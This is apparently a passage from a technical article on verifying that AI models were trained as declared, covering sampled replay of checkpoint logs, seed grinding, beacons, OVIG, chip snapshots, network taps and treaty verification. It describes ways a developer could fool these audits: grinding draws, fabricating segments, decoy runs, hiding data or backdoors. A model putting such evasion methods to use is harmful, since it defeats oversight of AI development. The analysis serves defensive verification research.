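The Inspector can respond by making p so small that no feasible number of attempts will help. Cryptographers often aim for 2⁻¹²⁸, but they accept 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, when an attacker gets only one try.

| Fabricated share f | Draws for p below 5% | Draws for p below 2⁻⁴⁰ | Draws for p below 2⁻¹²⁸ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 29 | 264 | 843 |
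| 1% | 299 | 2,759 | 8,828 |

2⁻⁴⁰ is weak against a Trainer that can grind. At 22 hashes per attempt, one graphics chip can make a trillion attempts in about 40 minutes, and a company that trains large models has thousands of chips. At 2⁻¹²⁸, the search would take even the world's Bitcoin miners, who together compute roughly 10²¹ hashes a second, about 240 billion years.

These numbers are a serious problem for a log of only 1,000 segments. The Inspector doesn't draw the same segment twice, so it needs slightly fewer draws than the table shows. With a tenth of the log fabricated, it needs 230 draws for 2⁻⁴⁰ and 559 for 2⁻¹²⁸, which means repeating more than half of the training. With ten fabricated segments, 2⁻⁴⁰ takes 934 draws. Reaching 2⁻¹²⁸ takes 991, which makes detection certain, because 990 draws still leave a chance of about 2⁻⁷⁸ of missing all ten.

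The Trainer also has to hand over much more data. For the 8-billion-weight model, with 96 gigabytes per checkpoint, 29 draws require about 5.5 terabytes of checkpoints and 230 draws require about 39 terabytes.

Long logs don't have this problem, because 843 draws from a million segments cover less than 0.1% of the training. Cutting the run into shorter segments would make the log longer, but the Trainer would have to store more checkpoints. A hundred times as many would take up 9.6 petabytes for the same model.

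Exact replay can avoid this problem. A Trainer with a log like Donaghy and colleagues', which has a hash for each of the 80,957 steps and a full checkpoint for every hundredth, can treat every step as a segment and recompute the states that it didn't keep. With 264 draws, the Inspector replays 0.3% of the steps, but the Trainer has to recompute about 50 steps to reach each drawn one, or roughly 16% of the run. That is a lot of computation, and it reduces the chance of escaping detection only to 2⁻⁴⁰. To reach 2⁻¹²⁸, the Trainer would have to recompute about half of the run, unless it kept more checkpoints.

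### Making each attempt expensive

Another approach is to keep the number of draws moderate and make the seed slow to compute. Suppose a run uses 1,000 chips for 90 days, or 2.16 million chip-hours. Fabricating a tenth of it saves 216,000 chip-hours. Grinding uses more compute than it saves if the expected number of attempts, 1/p, times the chip-hours per attempt exceeds 216,000.

| Draws | Expected attempts | One derivation must cost at least |
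| --- | --- | --- |
| 29 | 21 | 10,200 chip-hours |
| 100 | 38,000 | 5.7 chip-hours |
| 200 | 1.4 billion | half a chip-second |

An honest Trainer does the slow computation only once. With 200 draws it takes negligible compute, though the Inspector then replays a fifth of a 1,000-segment log. With 100 draws it takes 5.7 chip-hours, which is still small compared with the training run. Later auditors would have to repeat the computation unless the Trainer uses a verifiable delay function.

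This calculation assumes that the Trainer cheats to save money. A Trainer that wants to hide banned training data, or plant a backdoor worth far more than the run, may be willing to pay for 38,000 attempts.

A delay function slows each attempt, but the Trainer can still make many in parallel. If one derivation takes an hour, a Trainer with 1,000 ordinary processors can make 2.16 million attempts in 90 days. To keep the Trainer's total chance of success below 5%, the Inspector would need 167 draws instead of 29. The Inspector could shorten the 90 days by requiring a recent beacon value in the last leaf, which would prevent the Trainer from grinding until the run is almost over. But if a beacon is available, the Inspector might as well take the draw directly from it.

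### Taking away the Trainer's choices

Grinding only works if the Trainer can vary something in the commitment, so the Inspector might try to remove every free choice. The Inspector can assign the run identifier, forbid optional notes and timestamps, fix the order of the fields and allow only one way to write each number. It could also supply a secret key from which the Trainer derives all the salts. These rules are worth having anyway because they prevent disputes about file formats.

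A Trainer that fabricates a segment can still grind, trying different logs until the challenge misses that segment. It can do this because it also chooses the weights in the invented checkpoint. Flipping the last bit of one weight changes the root and has no other effect that matters, since the Trainer is already counting on nobody replaying the segment. Varying 24 such bits gives it 16.8 million different logs. Large checkpoints don't make the attempts much slower, because SHA-256 reads its input from front to back. The Trainer can alter a weight at the end of a chunk and redo only the last step of the hash.

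*Egalitarian computing* (2016) analyses the same difficulty in a puzzle meant to require a fixed amount of memory and work from every participant. The solver fills a long chain of memory blocks, and the solution counts if the hash of the last block ends in enough zeros. An honest solver has to refill the whole memory for each attempt. A cheat fills it once and then changes only the last block, which takes one hash per attempt. Opening a few random blocks rarely exposes the altered one. Always opening the last block doesn't help, since the cheat can alter an earlier block instead and carry the change forward.

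With exact replay, the Trainer has no free bits in its honest segments. If replay tolerates any error, it has some there too, because it can change an honest checkpoint slightly and stay within the permitted error.

### Adding a value from outside

Grinding works because the Trainer can compute the draw in private. If the hash also includes a public value that appears only after the Trainer has registered its root, the Trainer can still prepare many roots, but it cannot tell before registering one which would give it a favorable draw.

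Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use this approach in a protocol for owners of private datasets, such as secret test questions for AI models. The owner commits by registering a signed list of salted hashes with several independent servers. The servers then compute the seed from a later drand value and the hash of the commitment, and anyone can recompute the sample afterwards.

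A beacon value does not prevent the owner from registering many commitments at once and showing the auditor only the best one. Karamuk and colleagues give an example in which ten of 1,000 items are bad and the auditor samples 100. A single commitment escapes detection with probability 0.35, and at least one of five does with probability 0.88. Their servers therefore accept only one commitment under each name, and the auditor decides beforehand which name and which servers count. If at least one of those servers is honest, the owner is held to a single commitment.

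The owner can still try to drop a commitment after an unlucky draw. It sees the beacon value as soon as everyone else does, so it could claim that a server never answered and start again under a new name. To catch this, the auditor asks the servers directly what they registered under the old name. If the owner registered a commitment there and cannot complete it, the audit fails, even if the failure was genuine. For a training run, the identifier that the Inspector assigns can serve as the name.

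Using several servers can also accidentally create a choice of draws, because a commitment that reaches them at different times may get different beacon rounds. In Karamuk and colleagues' design, the commitment specifies a round, and each server either uses the second round after it or rejects the submission. In a test with three servers, all 807 accepted submissions used the intended round.

Once the hash includes a beacon value, it isn't obvious that it should also include the root. If it does, two copies of a false log that differ in one salt get independent draws, which raises the Trainer's chance of passing from 4.7% to 9.2%. If the seed depended only on the run identifier and the beacon value, inspectors would replay the same segments from both copies, so the copies would pass or fail together. To improve its chance, the Trainer would need a second log with different fabricated segments,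 and would have to do the training that the first log skipped.

On the other hand, including the root in the hash is a safeguard if the beacon leaks. Suppose the Trainer learns the beacon's value a month early. Without the root, it knows which 29 segments will be replayed and can fabricate the other 971, but with the root it still has to grind, and fabricating 971 segments would take about 10⁵⁶ attempts. A register that accepts only one root per run removes the drawback of including the root and keeps the safeguard, so including it seems the better choice wherever such a register exists.

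### A protocol that puts the pieces together

Su and colleagues use this combination in OVIG, for a provider that trains a model for a client. The seed is

seed = H("audit" ‖ root of the final model ‖ root of the checkpoint list ‖ later public value)

The later value can be a block hash or a beacon output. The seed selects a fixed share of the segments, and a committee replays each one. Neighbouring segments share a checkpoint, and the committee checks the first checkpoint against the declared model and the last against the delivered model.

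Most of OVIG's novelty is in how the committee compares a replay with the log when the two sides use different chips. A committee member replays the segment and gets slightly different weights from the committed ones. It computes the gradient of the same batch under both sets of weights, sorts the differences between the two gradients by size, and records the values at various percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th. The segment passes if every recorded value is below a limit, both in absolute terms and relative to the size of the gradients.

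The client or someone it appoints sets the limits before the provider starts, by running a short piece of honest training on different graphics chips, recording the largest differences and multiplying them by three. Su and colleagues used ten types of chip. They compare gradients instead of weights because some update rules shrink a deviation before it reaches the weights. They use percentiles because a single total can hide a large change to a few weights.

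The first tests covered four shortcuts: dropping one of ten parts of each batch, reusing an old gradient, computing at lower precision than declared, and altering the input. In each test, 200 of 1,000 segments contained the shortcut. The committee's check rejected all of these segments and none of the honest ones. The models tested were a language model, a text classifier, an image classifier and an image generator.

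Their harder test used an attacker who knows the limits. At each step, the attacker pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer, searching for the strongest push that still passes. The attack changed 86% of the targeted answers in the language model and all of them in the two classifiers when there was no check, but none under OVIG's limits. A limit on the total distance between the weights, in the style of Proof-of-Learning, became weaker as segments grew longer. At 2,000 steps per segment, it let the attacker change every target in the language model. Ordinary benchmarks did little to reveal the attacks. One attack on the image classifier succeeded on all ten targets but lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

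These results are relevant to the worry that a Trainer could add up many small pushes, each within the tolerance. In the language-model test, altering 100 steps moved a typical target about 0.0014% of the way to a different answer. At that rate, altering a million steps would move it about 14% of the way if nothing undid the pushes. This is reassuring, but it extrapolates ten-thousandfold from a 100-step experiment, and a cleverer attack might use the tolerance better.

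Su and colleagues checked all 1,000 segments in the shortcut tests, so the 0% success rate applies only to segments that are opened and doesn't measure the chance that a draw finds the bad ones. In their example of a million steps, with 2,000 steps per segment and 5% of segments drawn, the committee opens 25 of 500. A provider that altered a tenth of the segments would escape detection 6.7% of the time, and one that altered a single segment would escape 95% of the time. They rely on the provider's deposit to deter cheating despite these odds. They estimate that the deposit has to be about $493 if the committee draws 5% of the segments and about $2,436 if it draws 1%.

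Checking 5% adds 14.3% to the computation of the run, including the replays by all five committee members. A 1% check adds 3.1%, and a 10% check adds 28.4%. If every step is its own segment, the whole procedure with a 5% check takes 16 times as much computation as training, mostly because the committee keeps loading checkpoints and verifying paths. These figures exclude the work of setting the limits. They come from fine-tuning a single matrix of 25 million weights with an optimizer that keeps no running averages, so a run that updates a whole large model with Adam would need far larger checkpoints.

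OVIG depends on several assumptions besides binding commitments and an unpredictable draw. Most committee members have to be honest, the limits have to come from honest calibration, the provider has to keep its checkpoints available, and everyone has to act in their own financial interest. The calibration seems the most delicate. Limits measured on one dataset wrongly rejected 1.1% of honest segments on another, and Su and colleagues warn that limits may stop working after large changes to the model, the software or the hardware. An audit of 25 segments would then fail an honest provider about a quarter of the time. (They report much lower rates when the limits and the run match.)

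### When the hash leaves something out

The derivation also fails if the Trainer can change part of its claim without changing the draw. *Polynomial Multiproofs for Scalable Data Availability Sampling in Blockchain Light Clients* (Srivastava, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guards against this. It derives the challenge by hashing because many users download and check its stored proofs. The hash covers the commitments in order, the exact positions the proof is about, the layout of the group and the public setup. Otherwise, somebody could reuse a proof made for one group of positions with another.

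Many programmers have mistakenly left public values out of the challenge hash. In 2022 the security company Trail of Bits disclosed a series of these flaws in open-source proof software, which it named Frozen Heart. Each flaw let an attacker forge proofs. A 2023 survey by Quang Dao, Jim Miller, Opal Wright and Paul Grubbs found the same mistake in 36 implementations, covering 12 proof systems. In 2025 developers of the Solana blockchain twice had to repair a program for confidential payments because its hash omitted values that the prover supplies.

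The equivalent mistake in a training log would be to leave the dataset root out of the hash. The Trainer could then invent its checkpoints, compute the draw from the root of the log, craft examples to fit only the 29 drawn segments, and publish the dataset root last. Every drawn segment would replay correctly, and the Trainer would not need to grind. If the hash covers the dataset root, any change to the data produces a new draw, so the crafted examples would probably be in the wrong segments.

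The same goes for the code, the settings and any rounding log. In a live draw, anything the Trainer registers before the beacon value appears is fixed by then, even if the hash omits it, but a Fiat-Shamir derivation relies on the hash alone to ensure that the material was fixed before the challenge.

### Proofs of false statements

In 2025 Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov found a deeper problem that careful hashing does not fix. They attacked a widely studied type of proof system in which a prover convinces a verifier that a program produced a certain output. The verifier tests a compressed mathematical summary of the computation at a random point, and the Fiat-Shamir trick uses a hash to choose that point instead. They showed that for any hash function, someone can write a program for which the system accepts a proof of a false output. The program calculates the hash itself,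 so it can make the summary look right at the one point the verifier will test.

This attack doesn't seem to carry over to sampled replay. The Inspector reruns the drawn segment instead of checking a summary of it, so a committed end checkpoint that does not follow from its start fails, whatever else the training program computes. Predicting the hash would only help the Trainer choose which segments are drawn, which grinding already allows. The result may matter more to systems that replace replay with a cryptographic proof of every training step, if their proofs use the same method.

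A 2019 result by James Bartusek and colleagues is more relevant here because it concerns Micali's version of Kilian's protocol, which uses a Merkle tree and a hash that picks the places to open. Under strong assumptions, they constructed a collision-resistant hash function that makes the protocol unsound. So collision resistance is enough for binding, but it does not guarantee that a draw computed from the root behaves like a random one. Their function is artificial, and nobody has found a comparable weakness in SHA-256. For a training log that uses SHA-256, the best known attack on the draw is still to change a salt and try again.

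## What does a sound commitment still leave unproved?

Suppose the Trainer has registered a single root on time, a beacon that nobody controls has drawn 29 segments, and all 29 have replayed correctly. The Inspector now knows that the Trainer did not change its log after committing, and can be fairly sure that the Trainer did not invent a large part of it. But a Trainer can pass these checks with a false log, or with a true log that leaves out most of what its chips did.

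A developer can still deceive inspectors in three ways. It can spend months preparing a false log before it commits, alter one segment and hope that inspectors don't draw it, or log one run honestly and train another model without logging it. Drawing more segments does little against any of these.

### A false log prepared before committing

A forger who is allowed to choose the starting weights could pick ones that look random but lie close to the finished model, and statistical tests for randomness are too loose to rule that out. The forger could also craft the training examples.

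In 2023 Choi and colleagues tried to take both choices away from the Trainer with their dataset-based seed, which fixes the starting weights and the data order:

seed = H(H(d₁) ‖ H(d₂) ‖ … ‖ H(dₙ) ‖ r)

Here d₁ to dₙ are the training examples, and r is the 32-bit number the Trainer picks. Changing one letter in one example changes the whole seed.

To craft an example that pushes the weights in a chosen direction, a forger has to know the weights at the step where the example will appear. But those weights depend on the seed, and the seed depends on the example. The forger could avoid this circularity only with examples that push almost any weights in the chosen direction, and Choi and colleagues knew of no method for making them.

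The Inspector also has to confirm that the Trainer used this order. A replay can check this for the drawn segments. For the others, Choi and colleagues rely on the memory effect described earlier, in which a network does unusually well on examples it has just seen. If the checkpoints fit the declared order better than a random one, the Trainer probably followed it. This test needs at least two checkpoints per epoch, because with only one, every example falls in the same segment whatever the order.

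The same effect gives a limit on how much of the declared data the Trainer skipped. For each example, the Inspector measures how much the network's memory of it improved during the segment. It then finds the level that only the worst 10% of held-out examples fall below. If the Trainer skipped the whole segment, about 10% of the segment's declared examples should fall below that level too. If only 1% do, the Trainer skipped at most about a tenth of them, since

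skipped share ≤ (share of declared examples below the level) / (share of held-out examples below it)

Choi and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 by leaving out none, 5%, 50% or 95% of a segment's data. Using 1% of the data, they could distinguish an honest segment from one with only 5% missing.

The often-quoted figure of 1.3% of the original training compute covers only these tests. It assumes that the Inspector samples 1% of the data and that running a model on an example takes a third as much compute as training on it. Under those assumptions, 1.3% would allow about four evaluations of each sampled example. Replays take additional compute. The GPT-2 run had 18 segments, so replaying one would add 5.6% of the original training compute.

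The figure also reflects the state of the field in 2023. Choi and colleagues thought that differences between chips made exact replay impossible, and later work on deterministic training has weakened that assumption in the Inspector's favour. Changes in training methods have made the Inspector's job harder. In reinforcement learning, the training data don't exist when the run starts, so the Trainer cannot hash them into a seed, and Choi and colleagues say their protocol does not apply. Their largest test model had a billion weights, and they found that the memory effect grows with model size but weakens near the end of training, when the learning rate is low.

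These constraints do not stop the decoy run from the earlier example, because everything in it before the final jump is genuine.

### One altered segment

If one segment were altered, the ten draws in Nguyen and colleagues' tests would include it 12% of the time in their shortest log, which has 83 segments, and 1.5% of the time in their longest, which has about 664. An Inspector would have to replay 95% of the log to have a 95% chance of replaying the altered segment.

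A jump to a different model stands out by its size, but undeclared data are harder to find. Choi and colleagues took one of their 18 GPT-2 segments, which had about 490 million tokens each, and added either 50% more data from the same source or 5% more data in the form of code from GitHub, roughly 25 million tokens. The memory test did not detect either addition, because the Inspector cannot test examples it does not know about. The extra data did cause a spike in the size of the update, and replaying the segment exposed them.

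The Trainer can flatten the spike by skipping as much declared data as it adds, although the test for skipped data may then catch it. The Trainer could also use a lower learning rate than it declared. Choi and colleagues concede that their methods would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments, so they do not claim to detect copyright violations or inserted backdoors.

### Evidence from the chips

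To find a run that the Trainer left out of its log, Shavit proposed collecting evidence on the chips. At random moments, a chip's firmware (the low-level software that controls it) would briefly stop the chip, copy the model weights in its memory and hash the copy. It would store the hash where only the firmware can write, or sign it and send it to a server that the Inspector trusts. The Trainer would keep the copy. The moments have to be random, because a Trainer that knew them in advance could load fake weights.

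Later, the Trainer has to explain every hash by opening the copy and showing a log of a run that leads to those weights. A large model is spread over many chips, so each copy is only a fragment, but it contains millions or billions of numbers that another run is extremely unlikely to reproduce. The chip in effect makes a rolling commitment that the Trainer cannot withhold. A Trainer that had logged only a decoy could not explain the hashes from its real run.

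People with unlimited physical access to a chip can usually defeat its protections, so Shavit does not rely on remote reports. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, either in the data centre or at a neutral site. They would check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering.

The number of chips to inspect follows from the same reasoning as the number of segments to replay. Shavit assumes that each chip records a snapshot about once every ten days and that the Inspector wants to find a forbidden run within 30 days of its end. A chip used in the run then has a 95% chance (1 − e⁻³) of holding at least one snapshot from the past 30 days. Training a model like PaLM within a year takes about 82 H100 chips. If the owner has 1,000 chips, a randomly chosen one holds evidence of the run with probability 7.7%, and the chance that 29 inspections over the year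 all miss it is 0.923²⁹, just under 10%. For an owner with 100,000 chips, the Inspector needs about 3,000 inspections.

Shavit also estimated the size of a worldwide inspectorate. With ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10²⁵ operations would take about 232,000 chip inspections a year. If each inspector did 1,000 of these, the job would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021.

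A sound commitment does not prove that it covers every chip used for training. Data centres also use these chips for work such as climate modelling, and Shavit found no simple way for firmware to tell that apart from training. Some chips would therefore have to be exempt, and the guarantee would not cover them. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold before 2023 have no suitable security features. A chip maker could also collude with the Trainer and sign firmware that skips the snapshots. Shavit presented the scheme as a high-level design that still had open problems.

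### Network taps, and proofs instead of replays

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, proposed collecting the outside evidence from the cables between servers. Their design also removes the Inspector's replay. It works as follows:

1. Before training, the Trainer publishes a hash that covers a precise description of one training step, the dataset and the starting weights. The description stays private.
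2. The Inspector picks random examples from the committed dataset. The Trainer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description.
3. At every later step, the chips hash six intermediate results in each layer of the network, and the Trainer publishes the roots in a chain.
4. Devices on the cables between servers, called network taps, hash the data that the servers exchange.
5. The Inspector signs the end of the chain, which freezes it, and only then reveals the random seed that selects the steps and operations to check.
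6. For each selected step, the Trainer reloads the stored weights, repeats the work on its own chips and produces a proof that the results match both the chain and the traffic.

Without the taps, the Trainer would supply all the hashes and could make up a consistent set for computations that never took place. The taps force it to match a record that someone else made.

The proofs in steps 2 and 6 are zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a calculation was correct without revealing its inputs. Existing systems for such proofs work with exact whole numbers, so they prove a slightly different calculation from the rounded one on the chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to build the chip's rounding rules into the proof. To keep the proof practical, it covers 4,605 randomly chosen entries of each large matrix product. If 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is about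 10⁻²⁰. The Inspector would receive roughly 200 kilobytes and would not see the network's weights or design.

The proof replaces the Inspector's replay, but the Inspector still checks only a sample of the steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving one full step of a model the size of Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights, would take seven hours on 1,024 chips and cost $14,000. At that rate, proving all 100,000 steps of their example run would cost $1.4 billion, while the training itself costs $100 million. They instead suggest ten full-step proofs and about 10,600 smaller ones, most of which cover a single operation, for a total of $326,000.

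If the Trainer altered 1% of the steps, there would be a 90% chance that all ten full-step proofs missed them. About 100 of the single-operation proofs would land on an altered step, but each would expose it only if it covered an incorrect operation. The chain must also include the optimizer's running averages, or the Trainer could choose them freely, as in the earlier example with momentum.

Their estimate of the total cost to the Trainer is 2–10% of the training budget:

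| Part of the design | Estimated cost, as a share of training | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deterministic arithmetic | 1.6–8.2% | Measured on a 7-billion-weight model with eight H100 chips |
| Hashing intermediate results | 0.5–1.5% | Projected for an optimised program. A simpler one adds 1.6–3.3% |
| Storing the weights of the last 100 steps (81 terabytes) | Under 0.1% | Calculated |
| Proofs | About 0.33% | Calculated from assumed proving speeds |

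The estimate is far below the thousandfold slowdown in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* because the proof samples matrix entries and the Inspector samples steps.

The design is still mostly a plan. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of determinism, but only for one way of splitting a model across chips. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of backpropagation, the calculation of how each weight should change, at the scale they need, even for a model with a million weights and real floating-point numbers. They call this the riskiest of their 13 open problems and say a fundamental obstacle there would force them to redesign the protocol. The taps need an open device that hashes 400 gigabits a second and an agreed way of matching the bytes on a cable to the numbers in the model. They also cannot monitor traffic between chips inside one server. The first version excludes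 reinforcement learning and networks that activate only some of their parts for each input. For reinforcement learning, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest committing to the random seeds the model uses to generate text, so that the Trainer has to reproduce the same text later. They estimate a working prototype could be ready in about 36 months.

The taps would be useful against unlogged training on the same cluster even before the proofs work. If the Trainer runs more steps than it declared, its servers exchange more data, and the Inspector can count the exchanges. If it uses twice as much data as it declared, half of the steps train on examples that are missing from the committed dataset. Checking the inputs of seven random steps has a 99% chance of finding at least one of them. If the Trainer uses only a tenth more data than it declared, the Inspector would need to check 49 steps to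 have the same chance.

A tap cannot reveal a cluster the Inspector has not been told about. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026), a related proposal to use a cluster's traffic as evidence of what it computed, excludes undeclared chips from its scope.

### Replay in an international agreement

Baker and colleagues divide the verification of an AI treaty into checking what a state declares and finding what it has not declared. Replaying parts of a committed log belongs to the first task, where it helps establish that a model came from the declared data and code. It also supports the second task indirectly, through chip accounting.

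The Inspector counts the hours that the chips in a known data centre were active and compares them with the hours that the declared work should have taken:

hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed achieved in practice, often about 50% in training. Suppose 1,000 chips ran for 90 days, or 2.16 million chip-hours, and the declared training would take 1.08 million chip-hours at peak speed. At 50% utilisation, the declared work accounts for all the hours. But a Trainer that secretly reached 60% would finish it in 1.8 million chip-hours, leaving a sixth of the total for an undeclared model. An honest Trainer that managed only 40% would need 2.7 million chip-hours and would seem to be hiding other work. Baker and colleagues suggest helping honest operators reach the assumed efficiency, and combining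 the count with measurements such as power use, whose pattern over time may differ between kinds of work.

Replay makes the numerator of this formula trustworthy. Without it, a state could declare work it never did and use the hours for something else.

Baker and colleagues place these methods within six layers, each providing separate evidence: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters (combined with replay), whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. The layers that rely on people could catch all three kinds of cheating, since large AI projects employ hundreds of people who might notice that the declared log doesn't match their work. But a determined state might limit the secret to a few loyal employees. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical layers until research advances considerably. One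 of the open problems they list is how to recognise code and data designed to fool a partial replay.

Scher and Thiergart take a similar view of replay in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre would keep a register of what its chips did, inspectors would re-run parts of the declared work, and the state would then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. Re-running is difficult, they say, because it needs a computing facility that both states trust not to leak secrets. They say most methods they review need years of research, but physical access to data centres can often substitute for technology that does not exist yet. They also warn that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together, so inspectors may have to watch fairly small data centres.

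Others think the states can do without shared hardware. In 2026, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposed that network taps record the evidence and that the Trainer's side commit to it. Powerful machines with no outside connection would then recompute a random sample. Each state would need to trust only its own small, simple devices for hashing, comparing and limiting what information gets out. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace the recomputation if they become practical. The design avoids the hardest requirement in Scher and Thiergart's account, but it depends on sealing the replay machines well enough that neither side can use them to leak information or tamper with results.

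In 2026, people on AI safety forums debated plans to let data centres run existing models but not train new ones. One question was what replay adds once taps record all the traffic. Supporters of replay argued that a tap records only bytes, while a replay shows which program and weights produced them. Sceptics answered that traffic from forbidden training would replay just as correctly as traffic from permitted use, so somebody still has to read the program and decide what it does.

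How much the Inspector can learn about the replayed program depends on who trusts the replay machine. If the Inspector trusts it, the Inspector can read the program, but the machine may leak the Trainer's secrets. Limiting its output to a thousand bits a second would make stealing a model with a trillion weights take about 250 years, but a training method might fit in a few pages and could leak quickly. If only the Trainer trusts the machine, the Inspector can see just how much data goes in and out and how much computation is done. That may be enough to distinguish a large training run from answering requests, because the training run needs far more data and computation than any single request.

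The sceptics' objection is much weaker for a declared training run. The Trainer already admits to training, and the Inspector wants to know whether the declared data and code produced this particular model. The Inspector cannot tell this from traffic alone, because the traffic consists of gradients and intermediate results that mean little without the program that made them.

As far as public information shows, no frontier developer or government yet commits to its training checkpoints so that outsiders can choose segments to replay. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, but Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that the Act's enforcement relies on developers' reports about themselves. The closest public examples are research projects, such as Donaghy and colleagues' 1.6-billion-weight model with a published hash for every training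 step, and Liu and Sharma's software for a leaderboard of verified runs.
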